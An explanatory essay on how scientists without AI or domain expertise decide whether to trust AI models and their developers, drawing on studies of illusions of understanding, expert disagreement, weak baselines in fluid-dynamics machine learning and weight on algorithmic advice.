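# How scientists outside AI research judge AI experts and AI outputs, and how expertise affects the errors they accept

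## The claim that less expert users judge AI worse and trust it more

Scientists in fields far from computer science now use machine-learning models as research instruments. Bioengineers use them to look for antibiotics, climatologists to predict how sea ice will move, and papyrologists to read ancient scrolls. These examples come from Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, an interview with Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist of science at Yale University, and Molly Crockett, a cognitive psychologist and neuroscientist at Princeton University. Scientists who use such models often had no part in building them, and may be using them on questions somewhat outside their own training. Philosophers call this situation epistemic dependence, which means having to rely on others for knowledge that you cannot check yourself. Psychologists, philosophers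 and computer scientists have taken different approaches to studying how people in this situation decide what to accept, and whether knowing the subject helps them catch a model's mistakes.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a biologist who studies how zebrafish embryos develop is looking for the cause of a heart defect. She finds a mutation in the gene for an ion channel, a protein that lets charged atoms cross the cell membrane. She has never worked on ion channels. A collaborator runs the mutation through a machine-learning model and sends her the result, a 0.93 probability that the mutation stops the channel from working.

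The biologist cannot check the model because she does not know which mutations its developers trained it on, or whether its predictions scored 0.93 are right about 93% of the time. Leakage, in which developers test a model on information it should not have had, may have inflated its published accuracy. She cannot check the answer either. A channel physiologist might see at once that the mutation sits in a stretch of the protein that tolerates almost any change, whereas the biologist sees only that one letter has been swapped for another. An experiment would settle the matter in a few months, but she wanted the prediction largely to avoid that wait.

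### Two kinds of expertise

The biologist lacks two kinds of knowledge that the word "expert" tends to run together. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject an AI output is about, in this case ion channels. AI expertise is knowledge of how people build and test AI models and of what makes the models fail. Four people who received the same 0.93 could stand in four different positions:

- A channel physiologist who has never trained a model has domain expertise only. She may notice that the prediction contradicts decades of recordings from that part of the protein. She cannot say why the model went wrong, so she has little idea where it will go wrong next.
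- The engineer who trained the model has AI expertise only. He knows which proteins the training data covered and how often a score of 0.93 proved right in testing, but an absurd answer about this particular channel would look to him like any other.
- A biophysicist who records from channels and also trains models of this kind has both.
- The zebrafish biologist has neither, for this question.

The qualification "for this question" is needed because both kinds of expertise are specific to a subject and come in degrees. The channel physiologist is still a scientist when asked about soil bacteria, but she is a non-specialist, a person working outside her own domain expertise. So a finding about "scientists" applies to domain experts only if the scientists were working on their own subject. A finding that "less expert" people handle AI badly could concern either kind of expertise. Messeri and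 Crockett's claim is about domain expertise, because it concerns researchers who use AI to work in subjects they do not know.

### Believing the developers and believing the output

Deference means adopting a judgement because of who or what gave it, without checking the reasons. The biologist can defer to people by taking the developers' word that their model is accurate on this kind of mutation. She can also defer to an output by writing "non-functional channel" in her notebook because the model returned 0.93.

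A scientist can trust an AI model's developers without trusting one of its predictions, and vice versa. She might believe every figure in the developers' paper and still doubt a particular prediction, since a model that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She might also copy a prediction from a website without knowing who built the model or how they tested it. She can judge the developers by what they have got right before, what other researchers think of them and who pays them. To judge the prediction, she can check whether it fits the rest of her data and, as a last resort, do the experiment.

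The two are still connected, because an output reflects its developers' decisions. Messeri told Scientific American that AI models "represent the views and positions of the people who developed them". People chose the training data for the channel model and decided what counted as a broken channel. The biologist who accepts the 0.93 also accepts those choices, probably without thinking about them. In Yale University's *Doing more but learning less* (2024), Messeri says scientists get much less training in this social side of technology than in the technical side.

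### How trust in a tool could pass for understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature*, explain why they expect cases like the biologist's to go badly. They examined what scientists say they want from AI in about 100 papers, manuscripts, conference proceedings and books, by the count in HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. They sorted these hopes into four roles: a Surrogate stands in for human participants in a study, an Oracle digests the existing literature and proposes reviews or hypotheses, a Quant works through more data than people can handle, and an Arbiter evaluates research, for instance by predicting which published results would replicate. The channel model is closest to the Quant. In all four roles, scientists hope AI will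 bring more output and more objectivity than people manage unaided.

Nobody knows more than a fraction of what her work depends on. She relies on colleagues, textbooks and other laboratories, which psychologists call a community of knowledge. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are admitting AI tools to this community as if they were knowledgeable colleagues, and so trust them as they would trust such colleagues. Crockett blames the habit of describing the tools as humanlike or superhuman, and warns of "inappropriately extending trust to the information produced by AI". In the last step of their argument, the user mistakes what the tool can supply for something she understands herself, which gives her an illusion of understanding, the belief that she understands more about the world than she does.

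The central illusion of this kind predates current AI tools. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 everyday things work, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again. The second ratings were lower, and this gap is called the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. People seem to discover how little they know about a mechanism only when they have to explain it, and a tool that gives them finished answers removes that need.

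In the interview, Messeri uses the term a little differently, to mean the tendency to assume you know something because someone in your community claims to know it. Experiments in Sloman and Rabb's *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* tested this effect. People read short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, with no explanation of how they worked. Those told that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7, compared with 1.79 for those told that scientists did not, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016). In a second experiment, the difference mostly disappeared when the scientists' explanation was a government secret.

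The effect has also held up outside the United States. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found the predicted pattern in China in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*. But the effect is small. Every average was far below the middle of the scale, so participants knew that they did not understand glowing rocks and were only a little less sure of this when somebody else did. The people who understood the rocks in the story were also always "scientists", never a machine.

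Whether the effect carries over to AI tools depends partly on which feature of the experiment they resemble. They do offer the access that secrecy removed in the experiment, because the biologist can query the channel model whenever she likes. But participants rated their own understanding higher when somebody understood the phenomenon, and there may be nobody who understands why the channel model returned 0.93. On a strict reading of Sloman and Rabb, a biologist who knew this should not feel that she understands more because she has the number.

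There is reason to doubt that the biologist would be so strict. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that successful prediction by itself gives scientists the impression that they have an explanation. For example, in the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but the reason he gave would have produced wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. If a correct calculation could mislead Newton about how well he understood dice, an accurate model can presumably mislead a biologist about how well she understands her channel. Their essay relies on examples, so it makes the last step of Messeri and Crockett's reasoning plausible but doesn't test it.

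Messeri and Crockett describe two more illusions. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers mistake the questions AI can answer for all the questions there are. In the illusion of objectivity, they suppose that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it represents every standpoint. Messeri and Crockett fear that both illusions contribute to scientific monocultures, in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest and one error can spread throughout the field. A team's expertise affects this risk. If the zebrafish laboratory uses the model instead of collaborating with a channel physiologist, it loses the person most likely to say that the answer looks wrong.

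### The sentence about teams and its two citations

Messeri and Crockett apply all this to research teams that use AI to expand their expertise, and write that the members are "less qualified to evaluate" the results and "more prone to trust AI". The two sources they cite do not support reading this as something that researchers have observed in laboratories.

For the claim that less expert users judge AI worse, they cite Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, a philosophical argument that in some subjects only experts can tell who the experts are. The paper contains no experiment and is about choosing human advisers, and Nguyen thinks the problem is most likely to arise in morality and aesthetics. For the claim that less expert users trust AI more, they cite *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found that lay people followed advice more closely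 when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimates about a visual stimulus and forecasts of which songs would be popular. Neither paper studied scientists using AI.

The claim could still be true. Its first half, that less expert users judge AI worse, is close to true by definition, since a person who knows nothing about ion channels is less able to evaluate a claim about them. How much less able she is, and whether it matters once she has other ways to check, are empirical questions. The second half, that less expert users trust AI more, is a prediction about behaviour and could be wrong. Logg and colleagues provide some support for it, as they found that people with forecasting experience relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. But that expertise was in forecasting, which is different from knowing the biology behind a model's output.

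Trust is what people feel or say about a tool, while reliance is what they do with its advice. Logg and colleagues studied reliance, since they observed how far people adhered to advice. A scientist might tell an interviewer that she does not trust the channel model and still order reagents based on its 0.93.

Messeri and Crockett are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they list as an open question whether domain expertise protects against illusions of understanding. It may not. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes, in summarising earlier work, that experts as well as novices show the illusion of explanatory depth. Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that scientists, statisticians and methodologists may be even more inclined than lay people to trust their own reasoning too much, but they do not compare the two groups. Their claim is also about self-confidence, and an expert can overrate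 her grasp of how a channel works and still spot a wrong prediction about it.

### Ability to judge and readiness to trust

Messeri and Crockett's sentence contains two claims that need separate tests. One is that people with less domain expertise are worse at telling right AI outputs from wrong ones. The other is that they accept more AI outputs, whether right or wrong.

Suppose the channel model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and four people decide which to accept. The numbers below are made up to show how one of the two claims can be true without the other. A person makes a mistake by accepting a wrong prediction (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance).

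| Person | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Accepted in all | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded physiologist | 76 | 5 | 81 | 9 |
| Sceptical physiologist | 44 | 1 | 45 | 37 |
| Trusting non-specialist | 76 | 19 | 95 | 23 |
| Wary non-specialist | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The difference between the rates at which a person accepts right and wrong predictions measures their ability to judge. The open-minded physiologist accepts 95% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones, a gap of 70 percentage points. Her sceptical colleague has a gap of 50 points. Both non-specialists have a gap of zero, which means they are guessing. The total number of predictions a person accepts measures their readiness to trust, and it ranks the four people differently. The wary non-specialist and the sceptical physiologist accept about the same number, although only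 the physiologist can tell good predictions from bad. Psychologists who study detection tasks call the ability to judge sensitivity and the readiness to trust response bias.

Messeri and Crockett's sentence fits the trusting non-specialist but not the wary one, who holds back because she knows she cannot check the model. Lacking expertise is compatible with either attitude, and only experiments can show how common each is. The table also shows that expertise does not guarantee good use of AI. Because the model is right 80% of the time, the trusting non-specialist makes fewer mistakes than the sceptical physiologist, who can judge the predictions but rejects 36 good ones. Similarly, the experienced forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study relied less on the algorithm, which hurt their accuracy.

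The design of an experiment therefore determines which claim it can test. If experimenters show people only wrong AI outputs and count how many they accept, the sceptical physiologist accepts one, the wary non-specialist 10 and the trusting non-specialist 19. The wary non-specialist then looks like a better judge than the trusting one, although she is only harder to persuade. To measure ability, experimenters have to mix right and wrong outputs and report how often people accepted each kind.

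## How an outsider decides which AI researchers to believe

Suppose an AI research group announces that its model can predict, from DNA sequence and gene-activity data, which gene knockouts will give a zebrafish embryo a heart defect. The group says laboratories can therefore drop most of their knockout experiments. A rival group replies that the model does no better than a crude rule any biologist could apply. The zebrafish biologist knows more about zebrafish hearts than anyone in either group, but she knows too little about machine learning to say who is right about the model.

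### Why it can be rational to defer

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a layman without the evidence for a claim still has good reasons to believe it if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman may never have made the inquiry, may lack the training to make it, and may not understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig, who struggled with freshman calculus, says this describes his own position on relativity, but he still thinks his belief in it is rational. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

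Hardwig also attacks the ideal of always thinking for oneself, which he traces to Kant. A person who studies hard enough can stop depending on any particular expert, but nobody can do this in every field. Someone who tried would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Hardwig concludes that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to people he acknowledges as experts. A patient, for example, should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his illness.

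Hardwig counts people as experts on a question if they have made a sustained and systematic inquiry into it. The AI group has done this for its model but not for heart development, so it is an expert on only some of the claims in its announcement. The biologist has reason to defer to the group on how the model scored in testing. But she is better informed about whether laboratories can do without knockouts, because she knows what else knockouts are used for, such as showing at what stage a heart starts to go wrong.

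Hardwig holds that the layman's reasons are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this and argues that we can accept how much experts depend on one another without it. Whoever is right, Hardwig's reasoning is useful for judging disagreements. If the biologist believes in the model only because its developers vouch for it, her belief gives other people no further reason to side with the developers.

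Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, makes a more damaging objection. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. If so, Hardwig is wrong to assume that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's. The objection applies more strongly to an AI researcher's forecast that knockout experiments will disappear, which is a judgement under uncertainty, than to her report of how many test cases her model got right, which she measured.

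### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Hardwig gives the layman little help when experts disagree, beyond suggesting that he ask other experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who must choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other, without becoming an expert herself. He thinks that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's are better. He looks for these in the experts' arguments, their agreement with other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

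The alternative is to settle the disputed question yourself, which *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes as extremely unpromising because experts have the advantage of their training. The biologist can do a little of both, since half of the dispute is about zebrafish.

This helps her most with the **arguments**. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if she has. Most of what experts tell each other is esoteric to her, but she can see whether they answer each other's objections. If one group answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first group probably knows more, even if she cannot judge any single answer. Goldman warns against relying on quick and polished replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give those too. The biologist cannot assess how the group trained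 its model, but she can also read the list of mutations in its test set. She may notice that most of them are in genes that biologists already knew to be essential for the heart, in which case a model could score well just by recognising well-known genes.

**Agreement among experts** counts for less than it seems to, and Goldman uses probability theory to explain why. Suppose an AI researcher would endorse the model with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.3 if it does not. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that it works by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the biologist starts at even odds, she should now be 75% confident. When a second researcher agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

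P(second endorses, given that the first did and the model works) / P(second endorses, given that the first did and the model does not work)

If the second researcher ran her own tests and is as reliable as the first, this factor is 3 again, and the biologist's confidence rises to 90%. But if she repeats the first researcher's verdicts 80% of the time, whether or not they are true, the factor is 0.8/0.8 = 1. The biologist's confidence should then stay at 75%, even if a hundred more researchers do the same. (The numbers are invented, except the 0.8, which is one of Goldman's examples.) Agreement between experts who are not completely independent still counts as evidence if they are more likely to agree with a colleague who is right than with one who is wrong.

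Nguyen notes that other philosophers have challenged Goldman's argument against counting how many experts agree. For AI models, however, the independence problem is easy to find. Ten groups that train on the same public dataset and test on the same benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) will share any flaw in the data, while a laboratory that knocks out the genes will not.

The third source is **appraisal by other experts**, including degrees, posts and peer review. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established members of a field award them to people who have mastered its methods and accept what it regards as basic facts. Credentials therefore have the same independence problem as other agreement. A machine learning prize is also weak evidence of what the winner knows about embryos. The biologist would do better to ask a colleague in computational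 biology whose judgement has proved good on matters she understands. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. Hardwig would rightly say that this only lengthens the chain of dependence, but the biologist can now assess the first person in it.

**Interests and biases** are often the easiest evidence for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable report from a company is therefore weaker evidence than one from a non-profit, because the company's report would probably have been favourable anyway. The gap does not prove that the companies' reports were wrong, since a company might mostly pay for studies of drugs it already expects to do well.

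The same discount applies when a firm that sells access to an AI model announces that the model has made a discovery. Academic AI researchers also have interests, in grants and jobs, and so do rival groups that belittle the model. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. To attract funding, researchers may get into the habit of exaggerating the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, and then their agreement with one another counts for less too. But discounting a claim doesn't mean rejecting it, since the company that gains most from a model's reputation usually also knows the most about how the model works.

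Goldman thinks that **track records** may be a novice's best evidence. To use them, she has to know which answers were right, and he points out that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can judge it) later. Only an astronomer can work out that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Luck is unlikely to explain a good record if there are many possible answers. Suppose that one gene knockout in 20 causes a heart defect, and an AI group names 20 genes that it predicts will cause one when knocked out, before anybody has tested them. A guesser would get about one right. If a biologist knocks out all 20 and finds 12 defects, the group's model has picked up something real, and she can know this without understanding how it works.

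A scientist with a laboratory can often do this, although a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot do anything like it, as Goldman concedes. Once the scientist has confirmed in this way that some people are experts, she can also give more weight to the people they train and recommend.

### Is AI for science a cognitive island?

Track records help outsiders only if they can interpret them. Nguyen calls a domain obvious if it has tests whose results an average adult can interpret. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Subtle domains have no such test, and Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. A subtle domain can still gain credibility from an obvious one that relies on it. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work.

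Nguyen calls a domain a cognitive island if non-experts have no way to test expertise in it, either directly or through a link to another domain where they can. Nguyen rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that expert advice is useless on an island because only novices need it and they cannot tell who the experts are. Experts also need one another's help, and a person whose own judgement is fairly reliable may be able to choose a good adviser.

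But Nguyen does not think that advisers can rescue people with bad judgement, because such people will choose bad advisers. His example is a member of the Ku Klux Klan looking for moral guidance. The adviser he chooses strengthens the views that led to the choice, so his next choice is likely to be worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and finds it frightening because it can happen without anyone being lazy or malicious.

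By these conditions, a model's predictions about knockouts are on the mainland, because the biologist can knock out the gene and look at the embryo's heart. But to judge what a benchmark score of 94% means for her work, she would have to know whether the problems resemble hers, how well simpler methods do on them, and whether leakage has inflated the figure. These are mostly questions for people with AI expertise, so the score alone is subtle, but it is not isolated, because somebody can compare the model's predictions with experiments.

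Outsiders may not test experts' claims even when tests exist. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamps" for fields where the tests are so difficult or obscure that outsiders go without them for a time. His example is high-end finance, whose failings outsiders had trouble checking before the mortgage crash. AI for science probably has swamps of this kind wherever the decisive experiment takes years or costs more than a laboratory can afford. Without experiments to correct her, a biologist who is convinced that ion channels cause a heart defect might prefer whichever model predicts that they do, count its predictions as support for her theory, and judge the next model by whether it agrees.

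### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

For several years, outsiders had trouble judging claims about machine learning for physical equations. Physicists describe the flow of air, water or plasma with partial differential equations, which relate how quantities such as pressure and velocity change in space and time. Computers usually solve these equations approximately by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers have trained neural networks to produce solutions more quickly, and they typically advertise a network by how much faster it is than a standard numerical method, called the baseline.

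An outsider can easily misread such a comparison. In an invented example, a network solves a problem in one second with an error of 5%, and a standard solver takes 100 seconds with an error of 0.1%. The developers report a hundredfold speed-up. But on a coarser grid, the standard solver might reach an error of 5% in half a second, making it faster than the network.

Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed the literature for their 2024 paper, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*. They considered a comparison fair only if the two methods had equal accuracy or equal running time and the baseline was an efficient method for the problem. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method on a fluid-related equation, they judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. They also found evidence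 that researchers tended to report results that favored their methods and leave negative results unpublished.

Most of Goldman's sources of evidence would not have helped a physicist judge these articles. Dozens of groups agreed, and their members had the right credentials. Published successes looked like a track record, but reporting bias had removed many of the failures. The useful clue was in the arguments, but recognizing it took domain expertise, in this case knowing how fast a good conventional solver runs. A specialist in numerical methods who had never trained a neural network could have spotted many of the weak baselines that a machine-learning researcher without that background might well have missed.

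The literature had misled McGreivy himself. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025), he describes moving into machine learning as a doctoral student in plasma physics because he expected it to speed up physics research. He tried a widely cited kind of network on fairly simple equations and found it unexpectedly brittle. When he later compared other AI methods with state-of-the-art numerical methods on equal terms, the advantage their developers had reported usually disappeared. He discovered these problems by running the methods himself, which took him much longer than reading the articles had.

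There are also reasons to discount his findings somewhat. He and Hakim decided which baselines counted as weak, and a researcher who feels that a field has fooled him may judge it too harshly. The 79% covers only articles that claimed a win on one family of equations, so it is not an error rate for AI in science generally. They judged that sixteen of the articles did not have weak baselines, so networks may really be faster for some problems.

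### The enzyme announcement

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Researchers in Copenhagen say that they had already been working on the system for four years and had shared what they found with Claude. The New York Times reported their account in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

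The two accounts can both be true. "Helped to discover" leaves room for years of other people's work, although a reader who sees only the company's claim may not realize that. An outsider should judge the claim about the enzymes separately from the claim about credit. Biochemists can test at the bench whether the system exists and does what the discoverers say, regardless of who had the idea. No assay can measure how much of the discovery was Claude's, because that depends on what the researchers told the model, when they told it, and what it came up with that they had not.

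Both sides have an interest in who gets the credit. Anthropic sells access to Claude and benefits if customers think it makes discoveries, and academic scientists build careers on being first. Having an interest doesn't make either side wrong. By Goldman's point about followers, to the extent that Claude was working from the group's findings, its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. The dated record of the exchange would be better evidence than either side's description of it, especially if a biochemist with no stake reviewed it.

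### When an expert errs and an AI system corrects her

Scientists often get a model's output through another person, as the zebrafish biologist did when a collaborator sent her the 0.93. This makes it harder to tell whether she is observing the person's track record or the model's. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide their trust between the two. In the study, 157 people recruited online played students choosing courses with an academic adviser's help. For some, the session went smoothly. For others, the adviser missed that they had picked an invalid course, and the mistake was found in one of three ways: the adviser checked a rule book, the adviser consulted an AI assistant, or an AI assistant monitoring the session flagged it. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

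Participants who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less. With no AI involved, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 64 out of 100 on average, compared with 85 among those who saw no mistake. When the adviser consulted the AI assistant, the averages were 67 and 83. The assistant had caught the error, but its own ratings did not differ significantly between people who saw a mistake and people who did not. The drop in trust in the adviser looked smallest when the assistant monitored the session automatically, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant.

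Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in a medical setting with 166 people, who imagined themselves as patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. They watched a video of a technician who either made two errors and corrected them or made none. When the researchers pooled the two experiments, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, and trust in the AI assistant again did not change significantly. The one difference in the medical setting was that participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI system monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked it for help, and 4.6 when there was no AI. A few comments suggested that asking an AI for help can look like inexperience, though other participants thought it conscientious.

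The experiments don't show that people's trust in AI is unaffected by evidence, because the AI assistant was always right in both and nobody saw it fail. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the fall in trust in the human was significantly larger than any change in trust in the AI. And the participants were members of the public judging a course adviser or a technician, so the results may not apply to scientists judging a collaborator. Still, someone who followed Goldman's advice would have trusted the assistant a little more for catching the mistake, and on average these participants did not. If scientists behave in the same way, they will trust a collaborator who passes on a model's predictions less when she makes a mistake of her own, while their trust in the model stays about the same.

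### The cost of refusing to defer

A scientist who reads about weak baselines and then believes nothing AI researchers tell her until she has checked it herself would lose useful tools. Hardwig warned against this kind of intellectual autonomy. Suppose 10 of her 200 candidate genes cause the heart defect, and she can knock out only 20. If she picks genes at random, she will find one of the 10 on average. If she uses a shortlist of 20 from the AI group's model, and five of those genes cause the defect, she will find five, even though the model was wrong about the other 15.

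She can benefit from the model without believing its prediction about any particular gene, because she uses it to choose what to test and bases her beliefs on the results. After 20 knockouts she also has a small track record for the model on her own problem, which is more useful to her than its benchmark score. This works only where checking is practical. If each test took three years, she would have to choose between deferring to the developers and doing without the model, and Goldman's other sources of evidence would matter more.

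A biologist's domain expertise does not make her a reliable judge of AI either. Messeri and Crockett suspect that scientists may be inclined to defer to AI experts, and McGreivy was a physicist reading about physical equations when published claims misled him. Scientists can also be too sceptical, like the physiologist who rejected 36 good predictions. The biologist may dismiss a model because it contradicts a mistaken theory of hers, and if Mizrahi is right about experts' biases, she has them too. As a precaution, she can write down which of the 20 knockouts she expects to damage the heart before she looks at the embryos, so that the experiment tests her judgement as well as the model's predictions.

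## How much weight people give to AI advice

Suppose the zebrafish biologist guesses that knocking out a certain gene has a 40% chance of causing a heart defect. The AI group's model puts the chance at 60%, and when she sees this she raises her own figure to 55%. Psychologists describe such a change by its weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

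weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The biologist moved 15 points out of a possible 20, so her weight on advice is 0.75. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had copied its figure. The measure is less useful when the first estimate is already close to the advice. If she had started at 58% and moved to 60%, her weight on advice would be 1, although she had hardly changed her estimate.

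### What the right weight would be

A weight of 0.75 could be too high or too low, depending on how good the biologist's own estimates are and how good the model's are. Suppose that their errors are independent and that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low. The weight that makes her squared error smallest on average is then:

best weight = (her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (the model's typical error)²]

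If she is typically off by 10 points and the model by 5, the best weight on the model's advice is 100/125, or 0.8, and her weight was almost exactly right. If the model is typically off by 20 points, the best weight is 100/500, or 0.2, and she relied on it far too much. If both are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. Researchers use 0.5 as the benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person, and Logg and colleagues note that people usually move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice.

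By the same formula, an expert should usually give advice less weight than a non-specialist should. A channel physiologist who is typically off by 5 points should give the more accurate of the two models a weight of 0.5, compared with the biologist's 0.8. So if non-specialists move further towards AI advice than experts do, that alone doesn't show that they rely on it too much.

### The preference for an algorithm's advice

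In the basic design of Logg and colleagues' experiments, which Messeri and Crockett cite, people made an estimate, saw a piece of advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone in an experiment saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, so any difference in the weight they gave it was due to the label.

| What people estimated | Weight on advice, algorithm label | Weight on advice, human label |
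|---|---|---|
| The weight of a person in a photograph (202 people) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The chart positions of ten songs (215 people) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a potential date (286 people) | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with university participants (102 people) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Labelling advice as coming from an algorithm increased the weight people gave it by between 0.12 and 0.16. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice.

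The "algorithm" in these experiments was an average of earlier participants' guesses, not a machine-learning model. Logg and colleagues could therefore truthfully describe the same number as an algorithm's output or as other people's opinion. The advice was also good, at least for the photograph, where it was 163 pounds and the person weighed 164, so people who gave it more weight ended up closer to the truth.

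In a further experiment with 671 people, some read that their advice came from one person picked at random, and others read that an algorithm had produced it from 314 people's estimates. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The average of 314 similar, independent guesses has a much smaller error than one person's guess, and the formula gives it a best weight of 314/315. Participants therefore gave the algorithm's advice only about a third of the weight it deserved.

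### When the preference shrank

People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate where a US state ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any information about the state or making an estimate, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

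All of these participants were new to the algorithm and had not seen it make a mistake. Earlier experiments, whose materials Logg and colleagues reused for the airline task, found that people were less likely to choose an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed the human alternative. The results therefore apply more to a scientist's first encounter with a model than to her tenth, by which time she has probably seen it make a mistake.

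### The professionals who ignored good advice

To test the effect of expertise, Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people, recruited online, with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of that year, and the United Kingdom formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the events came from a forecasting tournament, and again only its label varied.

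The lay people gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice of either kind, less than the 30% typical in such studies. This fits the claim that people without expertise rely on AI more. But because the professionals were reluctant to take any advice, the experiment does not show that expertise makes people wary of algorithms in particular.

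The professionals, who moved less toward the advice, were about as accurate as the lay people when both groups thought it came from people, and less accurate when both thought it came from an algorithm. Moving less would have been right if the professionals' own forecasts had been much better than the advice, but their results do not suggest that they were.

Logg and colleagues' conclusion that the professionals were less accurate because they discounted the advice rests on only three events. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Brexit and 1.55 on the cyber sanctions, which it had considered only 12% likely. Someone who fully adopted the advice would have averaged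 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Moving part of the way toward the advice could still have helped people whose first guesses were wrong in other directions. The outcomes were also close, since the sanctions came on 29 December and Tesla fell 3,770 cars short.

The experiment also provides little evidence about domain expertise. The professionals were experts on at most two of the four questions, and the main analysis pooled all four, so it cannot show whether they resisted advice more on their own subject. The groups differed in other ways too. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, and the professionals were on average seven years older than the lay people.

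Other kinds of competence had different effects, so expertise can increase or decrease reliance on advice, depending on what the person is expert in. In the first photograph experiment, people who scored higher on a numeracy test gave the algorithm slightly more weight (a correlation of 0.21). In the experiment with the professionals, people who were more certain they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from either source.

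### Stated trust and actual reliance

Weight on advice measures how much people rely on advice. Many researchers instead ask people how much they trust AI, but people's answers can differ from how they act.

How much a person relies on AI advice depends on her trust in herself as well as in the AI system. If two biologists rate a model equally highly, the one who is less sure of her own judgement will follow it more often. Questions about trust also tend to be broad, and agreeing that AI has many beneficial uses is weak evidence that a person would accept a particular prediction about a gene. As Logg and colleagues point out, people can be attached to a first guess even when they admit that another answer is more likely to be right, so they may endorse an adviser and then not act on the advice. Someone with no time to check may also follow advice that she does not much trust.

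### Familiarity with AI and misleading explanations

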